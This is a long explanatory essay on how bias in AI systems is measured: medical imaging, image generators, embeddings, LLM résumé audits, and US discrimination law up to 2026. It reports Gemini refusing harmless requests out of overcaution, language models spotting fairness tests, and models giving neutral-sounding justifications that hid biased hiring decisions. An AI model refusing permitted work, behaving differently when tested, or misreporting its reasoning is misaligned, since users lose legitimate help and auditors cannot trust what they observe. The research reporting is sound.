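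In *Are Sex-Based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-Ray Diagnosis?*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested whether models perform differently for men and women because breast tissue makes the lungs harder to see. The gap in performance remained when they cropped the breast tissue out of the images. The relative performance for men and women also varied greatly between image collections. Anatomy should have much the same effect in every collection, so the researchers attributed the gap to features of the particular collections.

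There is also evidence that medical imaging networks use demographic information they don't need. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that a network can identify a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't do. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that networks use such information as a shortcut when they predict disease. Developers could remove the resulting gaps between groups at the hospital that supplied the training data, but the correction often failed on images from other hospitals. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer there. A hospital therefore can't rely on a fairness test that the developer ran elsewhere.

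A 2025 study by Yang and colleagues compared board-certified radiologists with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The models were more likely than the radiologists to miss disease in marginalized groups, and did worst for groups such as Black women. This makes it less plausible that the disease was impossible to see in those patients' images. The evidence that some networks serve these groups worse is now fairly strong, but the size of the original gaps is still uncertain. Measuring them would require images from enough patients in every group, with diagnoses confirmed by further tests.

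### Why small groups exaggerate disparities

Even with perfect labels, a measured gap can be much larger than the real one. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual ways of summarizing differences among several groups overstate them, because chance makes groups' results differ even when a model treats them all equally well. If a model's true accuracy in a group is *a*, and the tester examines *n* people from it, the measured accuracy has a variance due to chance of

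*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*

On average, the variance measured between groups is the true variance plus the average of these chance variances.

The table shows the average gap a tester would measure between the best- and worst-scoring groups even if a model were exactly 80% accurate for every group.

| People tested in each group | Two groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 points | 17 points |
| 500 | 2 points | 6 points |
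| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |

With ten groups of 50 people, a model that is equally accurate for every group will typically appear 17 points more accurate for one group than for another. Breaking the results down further, say by race and age together, widens this apparent gap because it creates more groups with fewer people in each. Leaving out the small groups is a poor solution because the model may perform worst on them.

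Lum and colleagues instead subtract the average variance due to chance from the measured variance. If ten groups of 50 have a measured variance of 0.0040, or a standard deviation of 6.3 points, chance accounts for about 0.0032. That leaves 0.0008, or a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Calculating a margin of error requires a further correction, because the common method of drawing repeated random samples from the test data and recalculating the disparity each time adds more chance variation. In simulations where all groups had equal accuracy, the 95% intervals never contained the true disparity of zero without the further correction, but contained it at least 99% of the time with it.

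The researchers also tested a model that predicted high incomes from the Adult census records. The share of high earners it correctly identified seemed clearly to vary by race and by age without corrections, but the corrected results were consistent with no difference. In the test data, 86% of people were white and only 0.9% were American Indian or Eskimo.

The gap in the British police test is too large to explain this way. The laboratory photographed 60 Black women, and their false match rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate is probably between 5% and 15%, still far above the rate for white women. But the claim that it is 100 times the rate for white women is much less certain. The 0.1% rate for white women seems to come from a single volunteer, and one more false match like hers would have cut the ratio to about 50.

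Small numbers can also hide a disparity. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) describes two studies of software that scans faces in the street. The force paused use of the software after receiving the first study, from Cambridge. Three months later it received the second, in which the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant bias and fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. The low false alert rate is reassuring, but errors this rare are hard to compare between groups. If the true rate for a group were 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 of its members would produce no false alerts about 37% of the time.

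## What observers expect, and the baseline for language and image models

Unlike a face recognition test, a request for a picture of an engineer has no single correct answer, because the engineer could be a woman or a man. Complaints about image models are usually about a set of pictures, for example that too few of them show women. Whether there are too few depends on how many there should be, and people looking at the same pictures often assume different baselines.

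### One request and four baselines

Suppose women make up 30% of the workers in an occupation and 40% of the people qualified for it. The profession's association wants women to reach 45% within ten years. Two image models each produce 100 pictures of someone doing the job. The first produces 30 pictures of women and the second produces 40.

| Baseline | Women expected | First model (30 women) | Second model (40 women) |
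|---|---|---|---|
| Present workforce | 30 | Matches | 10 too many |
| Qualified pool | 40 | 10 too few | Matches |
| Desired future | 45 | 15 too few | 5 too few |
| Equal shares | 50 | 20 too few | 10 too few |

The first model is accurate if pictures should reflect the people who do the job now, and Miessler would presumably call its results true but unwelcome. By the other three baselines, it shows too few women. People who have the facts right can still disagree about both models.

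The most suitable baseline for a picture can depend on its purpose. A newspaper illustrating an article about today's workforce has a reason to want 30%, while a school printing a careers leaflet may want equal shares so that girls don't conclude the job is closed to them. The qualified pool matters more when the question is whether employers hire fairly, and the US Supreme Court has considered it in employment cases. The present workforce also differs between countries, so the figure for one may be wrong for a user in another. A user who asks only for "an engineer" hasn't specified which baseline they want.

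Most users also see only a few pictures. A model that matched the workforce, which is 70% men, would return four men in a row about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and a model that aimed at equal shares would do so about 6% of the time. Four men in a row are therefore weak evidence of which model produced them. But a model that always drew the most typical worker would draw a man every time and fail all four baselines, even though "a man" is the best guess about any one worker.

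### Word associations that match the workforce

Software trained on ordinary text learns facts about the workforce along with prejudices. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers took embeddings that others had built from 840 billion words of web text, and calculated a score for each of 50 occupations:

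association with women = (average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words) / standard deviation of those similarities

The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each US occupation in 2015, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The same embeddings placed European American names closer to pleasant words than they did African American names, a pattern psychologists had already found in people's reaction times. They also placed men's names closer to words about careers and women's names closer to words about family. Caliskan and colleagues call some of these associations "veridical", meaning they reflect how things are. Narayanan adds in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* that algorithms have no good way to distinguish prejudices from facts about the world.

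A high correlation doesn't prove that the associations are accurate. A measure that doubled every difference between occupations, putting one with 30% women at 10% and one with 70% women at 90%, would still correlate perfectly with the true figures. Other studies have also found weaker correlations. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 for 62 British occupations. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), the associations account for 46% of the variation among American occupations, a correlation of about 0.68, and they follow changes in women's employment over the decades. Embeddings contain real information about who does which job, but they are a poor substitute for employment statistics.

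Whether such an association is a fault depends on its use. In an example from The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?*, a scholar tracking male and female characters in old novels needs the gender associations. But an employer who judged how "professional" applicants were by how closely their résumés matched career words could mark women down for their names. Narayanan recommends leaving the representation of language alone and controlling how a system acts on it. That is good advice for the employer, who can decide what the hiring software may use, but it helps the designer of an image model less, because the designer still has to decide what the pictures should show.

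### Image search and what viewers already believe

Designers of search engines faced this choice before image models existed. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google image results for a range of occupations in July 2013. They paid people to label the sex of those pictured and kept the 45 occupations with usable labels.

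The share of women in the image results was close to their share of the real workforce. For an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, the researchers would expect about 45% of the pictures to show women. They found some evidence that the results exaggerated existing imbalances, though it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Many pictures of female construction workers were also sexualized caricatures, so a search engine could have shown the right number of women and still misrepresented them.

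In the same study, participants estimated the percentage of women in various occupations before they saw any pictures, and their estimates accounted for about 72% of the variation in the true figures. At least for American occupations, then, people who object to such pictures may know that most workers in an occupation are men and still think that search results should show more women.

Two weeks later, the participants estimated again after seeing search results in which the researchers had changed the share of women. Replacing all-male results with all-female ones would raise an estimate by about seven percentage points. By the same calculation, raising the share of women from 30% to 50% would raise it by only 1.4 points. The researchers suggest that repeated exposure could have a larger effect, but they measured only one viewing. Participants also gave higher ratings to results that matched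 the usual sex of people in the job, so a search engine that optimized for user satisfaction might move further from equal shares. Kay and colleagues say designers could accept or exaggerate stereotypes, match the workforce, or balance the sexes, and they deliberately don't choose among these options.

### Google's correction and its errors

In February 2024 Google began letting users of its Gemini app create pictures of people, then suspended the feature about three weeks later. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the app's apparent refusal to show white people.

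Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

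The episode supports Domingos's warning that attempts to remove bias can add it. German soldiers of the 1940s have a historical baseline, and Google's correction moved the pictures away from it. But the historical record doesn't determine what an unnamed football player should look like, so Google may still have been right to vary those pictures. A designer can't apply one correction to every request, because the system first has to determine whether the user has left the person's ethnicity open.

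### Questions of fact and questions of value

Many tests of language models have a similar flaw. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of fairness test questions and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as bias. A model could get a perfect score on those 32 by ignoring group membership.

Some questions are about how the world is, such as which group was overrepresented among social service assistants in 2020. Others are about how it should be, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. Some tests don't make clear which kind of question is meant, for example when a model has to complete "The woman worked as…". A request for a picture of an engineer, with no further details, is also ambiguous because the user may want to see either the present workforce or a more equal one.

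Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions, four factual and four about values. In half the questions of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They calculate two scores:

difference awareness = questions where the model correctly picks a group / questions where the groups differ

contextual awareness = questions where the model correctly picks a group / (those questions + questions where it picks a group although the groups should be treated alike)

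If a model picks the correct group in 700 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 300 of the other 1,000, it scores 70% on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. Guessing gives about 33% on each. The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 95% on older fairness tests but seldom scored above 75% on the new ones. More capable models generally had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

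Instructions to be unbiased usually lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. For example, a model would correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after such an instruction it would answer that neither sex was. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the factual questions because a wrong answer may only mean that a model lacks the knowledge. That is a reasonable concern about the overall scores, but a lack of knowledge can't explain why a model would abandon a correct answer when told to be unbiased.

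The questions about values have a different weakness. Someone who opposes special efforts to recruit Black management analysts would get the question on that topic wrong without being mistaken about any fact. Wang and colleagues recognize this and advise users to choose the sets that fit their purposes rather than average all eight.

### Whether people see bias because they expect it

Psychologists have tested whether people judge the same decisions differently when they believe an algorithm made them. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge report nine experiments in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024). Participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings after seeing relevant details, such as star ratings, and a photograph or name that revealed something irrelevant, such as the person's race or age. They then saw a summary of either their own ratings or the ratings of an algorithm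 trained on their own, and judged how much the irrelevant feature had influenced the ratings in the summary.

Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when researchers showed them their own ratings and falsely attributed them to an algorithm. According to Morewedge's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* (Boston University), the effect persisted when participants could earn money by matching another person's judgment of the same ratings. It also appeared among members of the disadvantaged group. But participants thought that star ratings, a legitimate influence, had affected the algorithm and themselves equally.

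These experiments only partly support the claim that bias lies in observers' expectations. They show that a person's impression of bias can change while the decisions stay the same. But participants saw about as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's, so they were lenient towards themselves rather than unusually suspicious of algorithms. Morewedge argues that this is because people look for conscious prejudice in their own decisions, and find none, but judge anyone else's by the results. Participants were also more likely to correct their own ratings when they thought an algorithm had made them, and the corrected ratings were less biased, so the bias didn't exist only in their expectations.

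People can also miss real bias. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, 130 participants worked with a hiring algorithm that the researchers had deliberately biased, and 76 of them didn't notice the bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had shifted their answers equally. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system is fair, and a complaint alone doesn't prove that it is biased.

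### Résumés that differ only in a name

Hiring offers a baseline that needs no workforce statistics. Researchers can test a model the way earlier studies tested employers, by giving it two copies of the same résumé, one with a name common among Black Americans and the other with a name common among white Americans. Since the qualifications are identical, the expected difference in how the model rates them is zero.

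In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 such pairs for real American job advertisements and asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. It treated both applicants alike in the rest, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. A field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. The table shows results for four of the models, including those from a similar test for sex.

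| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 points in favour of White names | 1.9 points in favour of men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point in favour of Black names | 2.1 points in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 points in favour of Black names | 0.2 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later clearly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, though two of those gaps were small enough to be due to chance. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap by sex, 5.8 points in favour of women. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair.

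GPT-3.5-turbo and the later models favoured opposite groups when given the same résumés for the same jobs, so at most one of those patterns could reflect a real difference between applicants. If applicants with one kind of name did perform better than their résumés suggest, an accurate model would use the name, and a gap of zero would be the wrong baseline for accuracy. An employer could still have good reason to forbid using names this way.

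Someone who wants a more equal workforce might welcome a small advantage for Black applicants or women. That goal would be a reason for an employer to adopt such an advantage openly and decide its size, but it is a weak defence of one that the employer doesn't know about and that may disappear when the employer changes models.

### Why the results point in different directions

One likely reason is that companies train their models differently. Gao and colleagues suggest that the later training companies use to shape a model's behaviour first reversed the preference for White names and then moved some models towards neutrality. The results for OpenAI's three successive models fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test the training itself, and their panel had only one model from 2023.

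The bias a model shows also depends on the details in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when they gave models a simple hiring task and told them not to discriminate. They then added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so an employer who read their written reasoning would not have found the problem.

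Models can also favour different groups on different questions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. The average estimate for men was higher in every comparison, by 1% to 3%. This question may be ambiguous, since an estimated salary could mean what employers would pay or what the applicant deserves. The lower pay recommended for women in the first study is harder to excuse as a description of the labour market.

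Part of the difference in the salary estimates came from wording, because the male versions included words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Men still got clearly higher estimates in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the original gap. Names have a similar problem, because they suggest social class as well as race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) calls its own names "a deliberately coarse proxy" for how people perceive an applicant's group. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), adding a name to a résumé raised its score in some models and lowered it in others.

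Some reported gaps may be due to chance or to the design of the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They planned 36 comparisons between groups, of which about two would seem significant by chance at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none remained significant. In rankings of four applicants, being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places on average, which was at least as large as any effect of race they measured.

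Vohra and Ravikiran also gave models the usual kind of test, with four applications that were identical except for the names. Every model ranked them equally, and when asked the purpose of the request, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. The equal rankings don't necessarily conceal a preference, since the models also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed. To get a more informative result, the researchers mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names among them, so that no single request looked like a test.

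This result is good evidence against large racial gaps in these models under simple instructions. It is consistent with Karvonen and Marks, who also found little bias with simple instructions and large gaps only after they added details about the employer. Employers therefore have to test a model with the same prompt, company information and type of decision that they will use in practice.

Karvonen and Marks also found a way to reduce the gaps that worked across their prompts. They compared a model's internal activity on text about people of different races or sexes, and identified the direction in which the activity differed. While the model evaluated applicants, they moved its activity to the midpoint along that direction. The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below one, with little loss of general ability in most models. The method suits résumé screening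 because the employer wants an applicant's name to make no difference. The same change could be harmful in a model used to answer questions about women's share of an occupation, or to generate pictures of a particular army's soldiers.

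## What the law accepts as proof of discrimination

Employers who test their hiring software may find a gap between groups that nobody intended. American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats people worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the employer's motives.

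### Proving intent

People rarely admit to discriminating, so courts infer intent from the circumstances, which can include unequal results. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted that statistics and workers' accounts could together establish an initial case that an employer had a pattern of intentional discrimination.

A state can foresee a disparity without intending it. Massachusetts once gave veterans priority for civil service jobs, at a time when nearly all veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) because nobody had shown that the state adopted it to keep women out.

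The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection prohibits only intentional discrimination, and only by governments. A defendant in Broward County who challenged the COMPAS risk score on this ground would need evidence that officials used the score at least partly because it harmed Black defendants. ProPublica's error rates could not show that on their own.

The ban on intentional discrimination also limits how an employer can correct a disparity. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. The separate thresholds that Hardt and colleagues use to equalize error rates would therefore probably be illegal in American hiring. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled that this was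 intentional discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

### Three steps from *Griggs* to the 1991 Act

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employment case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not just the motives behind them.

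In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned Alaskan salmon canneries where most cannery workers were not white and most other employees were. The Court held that comparing the two workforces proved little, and that workers had to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. It also left workers with the burden of persuading a court that the practice was unjustified. Congress reversed that last point in the 1991 Act, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A case now has three steps, which the National Women's Law Center (2026) sets out in plain terms:

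1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example because it predicts who will do the job well.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

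A disparity therefore obliges an employer to justify its practice, but does not by itself prove discrimination. The first step may be easier with software than it sounds, because the Act allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if the worker shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis. A model that combines hundreds of inputs into a single score seems to qualify, so a worker might not have to identify which input is responsible for the disparity.

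The second step requires evidence that the software works, which Narayanan found missing from bias audits of hiring tools. Employers usually provide it through a validation study, which may compare applicants' scores with their later performance. That comparison depends on how the employer recorded performance. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court rejected a study partly because supervisors had ranked workers by a standard so vague that nobody could tell what they had measured.

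At the third step, a worker could propose a model that is equally accurate but has smaller gaps between groups. Researchers have learned to search for such models. Courts and agencies now disagree about how well the alternative has to perform.

### The four-fifths guideline

Four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978, which include the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap, and the Supreme Court has suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations is suspect. The table applies both tests to three hypothetical employers.

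| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate as a share of men's | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 70% | 1 |
| Large firm | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,200 of 10,000 (42%) | 84% | 11 |
| Firm with an easy first test | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 89% | 7 |

The small firm fails the four-fifths test, but a gap of that size would arise by chance more than a third of the time. If it had hired one more woman, it would have reached exactly 80%. The large firm passes, although chance could hardly explain its gap. At the men's hiring rate, it would have hired 800 more women. The third firm also passes, yet its test rejects women three times as often as men. The guidelines address some of these problems by letting agencies disregard a large gap based on very few people and act on a smaller one that is statistically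 and practically significant.

The result also depends on which part of the process you examine. If an employer uses three screening stages and women pass each at 85% of the men's rate, every stage satisfies the guideline, but the women's overall rate is only 61% of the men's (0.85³). A balanced final result also doesn't excuse an unfair stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, but the Supreme Court still allowed Black candidates who had failed the test to challenge it.

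### The change of course in Washington

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. According to the Justice Department, the order objected to a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. That phrase describes the three steps poorly, because an employer can defeat the presumption by showing that its practice is job-related and necessary, unless the worker identifies a better alternative.

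On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, published the government's full legal argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office was answering a question from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. It argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group disproportionately, so employers who fear lawsuits will start making decisions by race. It also argues that the government can't pressure employers to discriminate by race, since it can't do so itself. The office concludes that a disparity should lead to liability only when the circumstances suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

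The office's opinion draws on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a similar requirement into part of the Voting Rights Act. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, interprets the office's opinion as a request for the Court to "update" *Griggs* in the same way. The table shows how the office would change each step.

| Step | Usual reading | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
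|---|---|---|
| Cause | The worker shows that a particular practice caused the disparity | The same, with supporting facts from the first filing onwards |
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary, often with a validation study | The practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and courts presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related |
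| Alternative | Another practice would meet the employer's needs with a smaller disparity | The other practice must also be equally effective, including in cost |

These changes could decide a case about software. Suppose an employer's model selects far fewer women than men, and another model closes most of the gap but predicts performance slightly less well. Under the usual reading, a worker could argue that the second model is good enough for the employer's needs. Under the office's reading, even a small loss of accuracy would probably defeat the claim, and the employer would also win if people could reasonably disagree about the two models' effectiveness.

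The text of the 1991 Act gives the office's third change rather weak support. The Act doesn't contain the words "equally effective", and it defines an alternative practice by the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. Yet the office relies partly on *Wards Cove* for its stricter standard. The office also cites a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined the relevant part.

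The office has a better argument about the second step. Title VII doesn't define "job related" or "business necessity", and the 1978 guidelines require an employer to document 34 items in one common type of validation study, which is a lot to ask of a small firm. But the guidelines could require less paperwork without courts presuming that a test is job-related. That presumption would most help sellers of software that looks relevant to a job but that nobody has properly tested.

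In the opinion, the office treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity as evidence of discrimination. But it also states that a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer who chooses between two equally accurate models and picks one because it narrows a racial gap might therefore face a claim of intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintended bias.

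### Replies to the opinion, and whom it binds

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson disagree in a response whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the office misdescribes the doctrine, which does not require employers to hire in proportion to race, and that it offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They see no conflict between the doctrine and the Constitution, and think courts should apply the standard Congress put in the statute.

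They are right about the text, since Title VII expressly says it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. The office's main example of pressure on employers is *Ricci*, where the city reacted to a disparity by making a decision based on race. But the city lost, so the law already prohibits the response the office fears. The office replies that the city's behaviour shows the incentive exists. One case can't show how common such behaviour is, and neither side appears to have measured it.

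Under the Justice Department's opinion, courts can infer intent from statistics. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* quotes a former department official who went too far in objecting that the opinion recognizes discrimination only when someone openly admits to it. The larger problem is that inferring intent from statistics works poorly for software. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of need put sick Black patients at a disadvantage, although nothing suggests that its designers intended this. A similar mistake in a hiring model would be hard to challenge if the law covered only cases where intent was likely.

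The opinion doesn't change Title VII or bind courts, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers. Kim and Johnson write that it deserves no special weight outside the executive branch, and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC. Workers can still sue under the three-step test but can expect less help from the federal government.

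The EEOC has since acted on the opinion. Its commissioners voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to withdraw the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The National Law Review had reported that the change was planned to take effect in January 2027, and that the EEOC said it would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

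On the same day, the commissioners voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). These figures usually weren't enough to prove discrimination, but investigators often looked at them first when opening an inquiry. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that some companies misused the data to favour certain groups and that the agency can still demand figures from an employer under investigation. That power is less useful for deciding which employers to investigate.

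### Lending and public programmes

Different statutes cover lending. The Supreme Court ruled in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. It warned that a statistical disparity alone must not be enough to prove a claim. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers credit of all kinds, also allows disparate-impact claims. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under that Act.

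The legal doctrine affects which evidence matters. The two-point gap that Federal Reserve economists found between mortgage applicants with similar files bears mainly on disparate treatment. A disparate-impact claim could also challenge the credit scores and automated recommendations, and require a lender to justify relying on them.

Title VI of the 1964 Act covers programmes that receive federal money, including many police departments. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't bring disparate-impact claims under it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations.

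### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the first American case to broadly challenge the software that employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40, sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used Workday's software. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the software disadvantages Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

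Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports Judge Lin's latest ruling, on June 22, 2026. Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws don't protect people who live elsewhere and apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin rejected this argument because the plaintiffs allege that the company acted unlawfully from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a disability claim, which alleges that the software screens people out using signs of illness, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure for adding it.

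Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that it tests them for harm to protected groups, and that they consider only job qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. That last point is a good answer to a charge of intentional discrimination but a weak one to a charge of disparate impact. The redlining bank in the earlier example never asked about race either. Similarly, a year in hospital may leave a gap in someone's work history, and a model can penalize the gap without any information about the illness.

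No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The plaintiffs still have to show that the software selected some groups at lower rates, and that the software, rather than differences between applicants or decisions by employers' own staff, caused the difference in rates. Workday could then try to justify its methods.

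The Justice Department's opinion may have limited bearing on this case because it expressly leaves aside age discrimination claims, and the plaintiffs also rely on state law and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

### Montgomery County and the choice of comparison

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case that could affect how people prove intentional discrimination. It concerns four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the district began considering the poverty levels of applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American students then fell. The district later introduced a lottery for pupils who score high enough on standardized tests, and pupils from richer schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores to enter it. A parents'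 group argues that the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans, while the district calls it a colour-blind lottery.

The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils still made up at least as large a share of those admitted as of applicants. The Supreme Court will consider whether people who claim that a neutral policy targeted their group must show that it harmed the group disproportionately. If they must, the result depends on what the group's share of places is compared with.

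| Comparison | Places expected | Result under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 30 | 5 more |
| Previous policy | 45 | 10 fewer |
| Ranking by test score alone | 50 | 15 fewer |

The parents' lawyers argue that if courts look only at the share of applicants, a government can set racial targets, meet them and avoid any inquiry into its motives. The objection is strong because a school that deliberately rejected pupils because of their race would wrong them even if their group still had more than its share of places. But a fall from 45 places to 35 (invented numbers) doesn't prove intent. The district might have wanted to help pupils from poor schools and accepted the effect on other groups, much as Massachusetts did when it favoured veterans.

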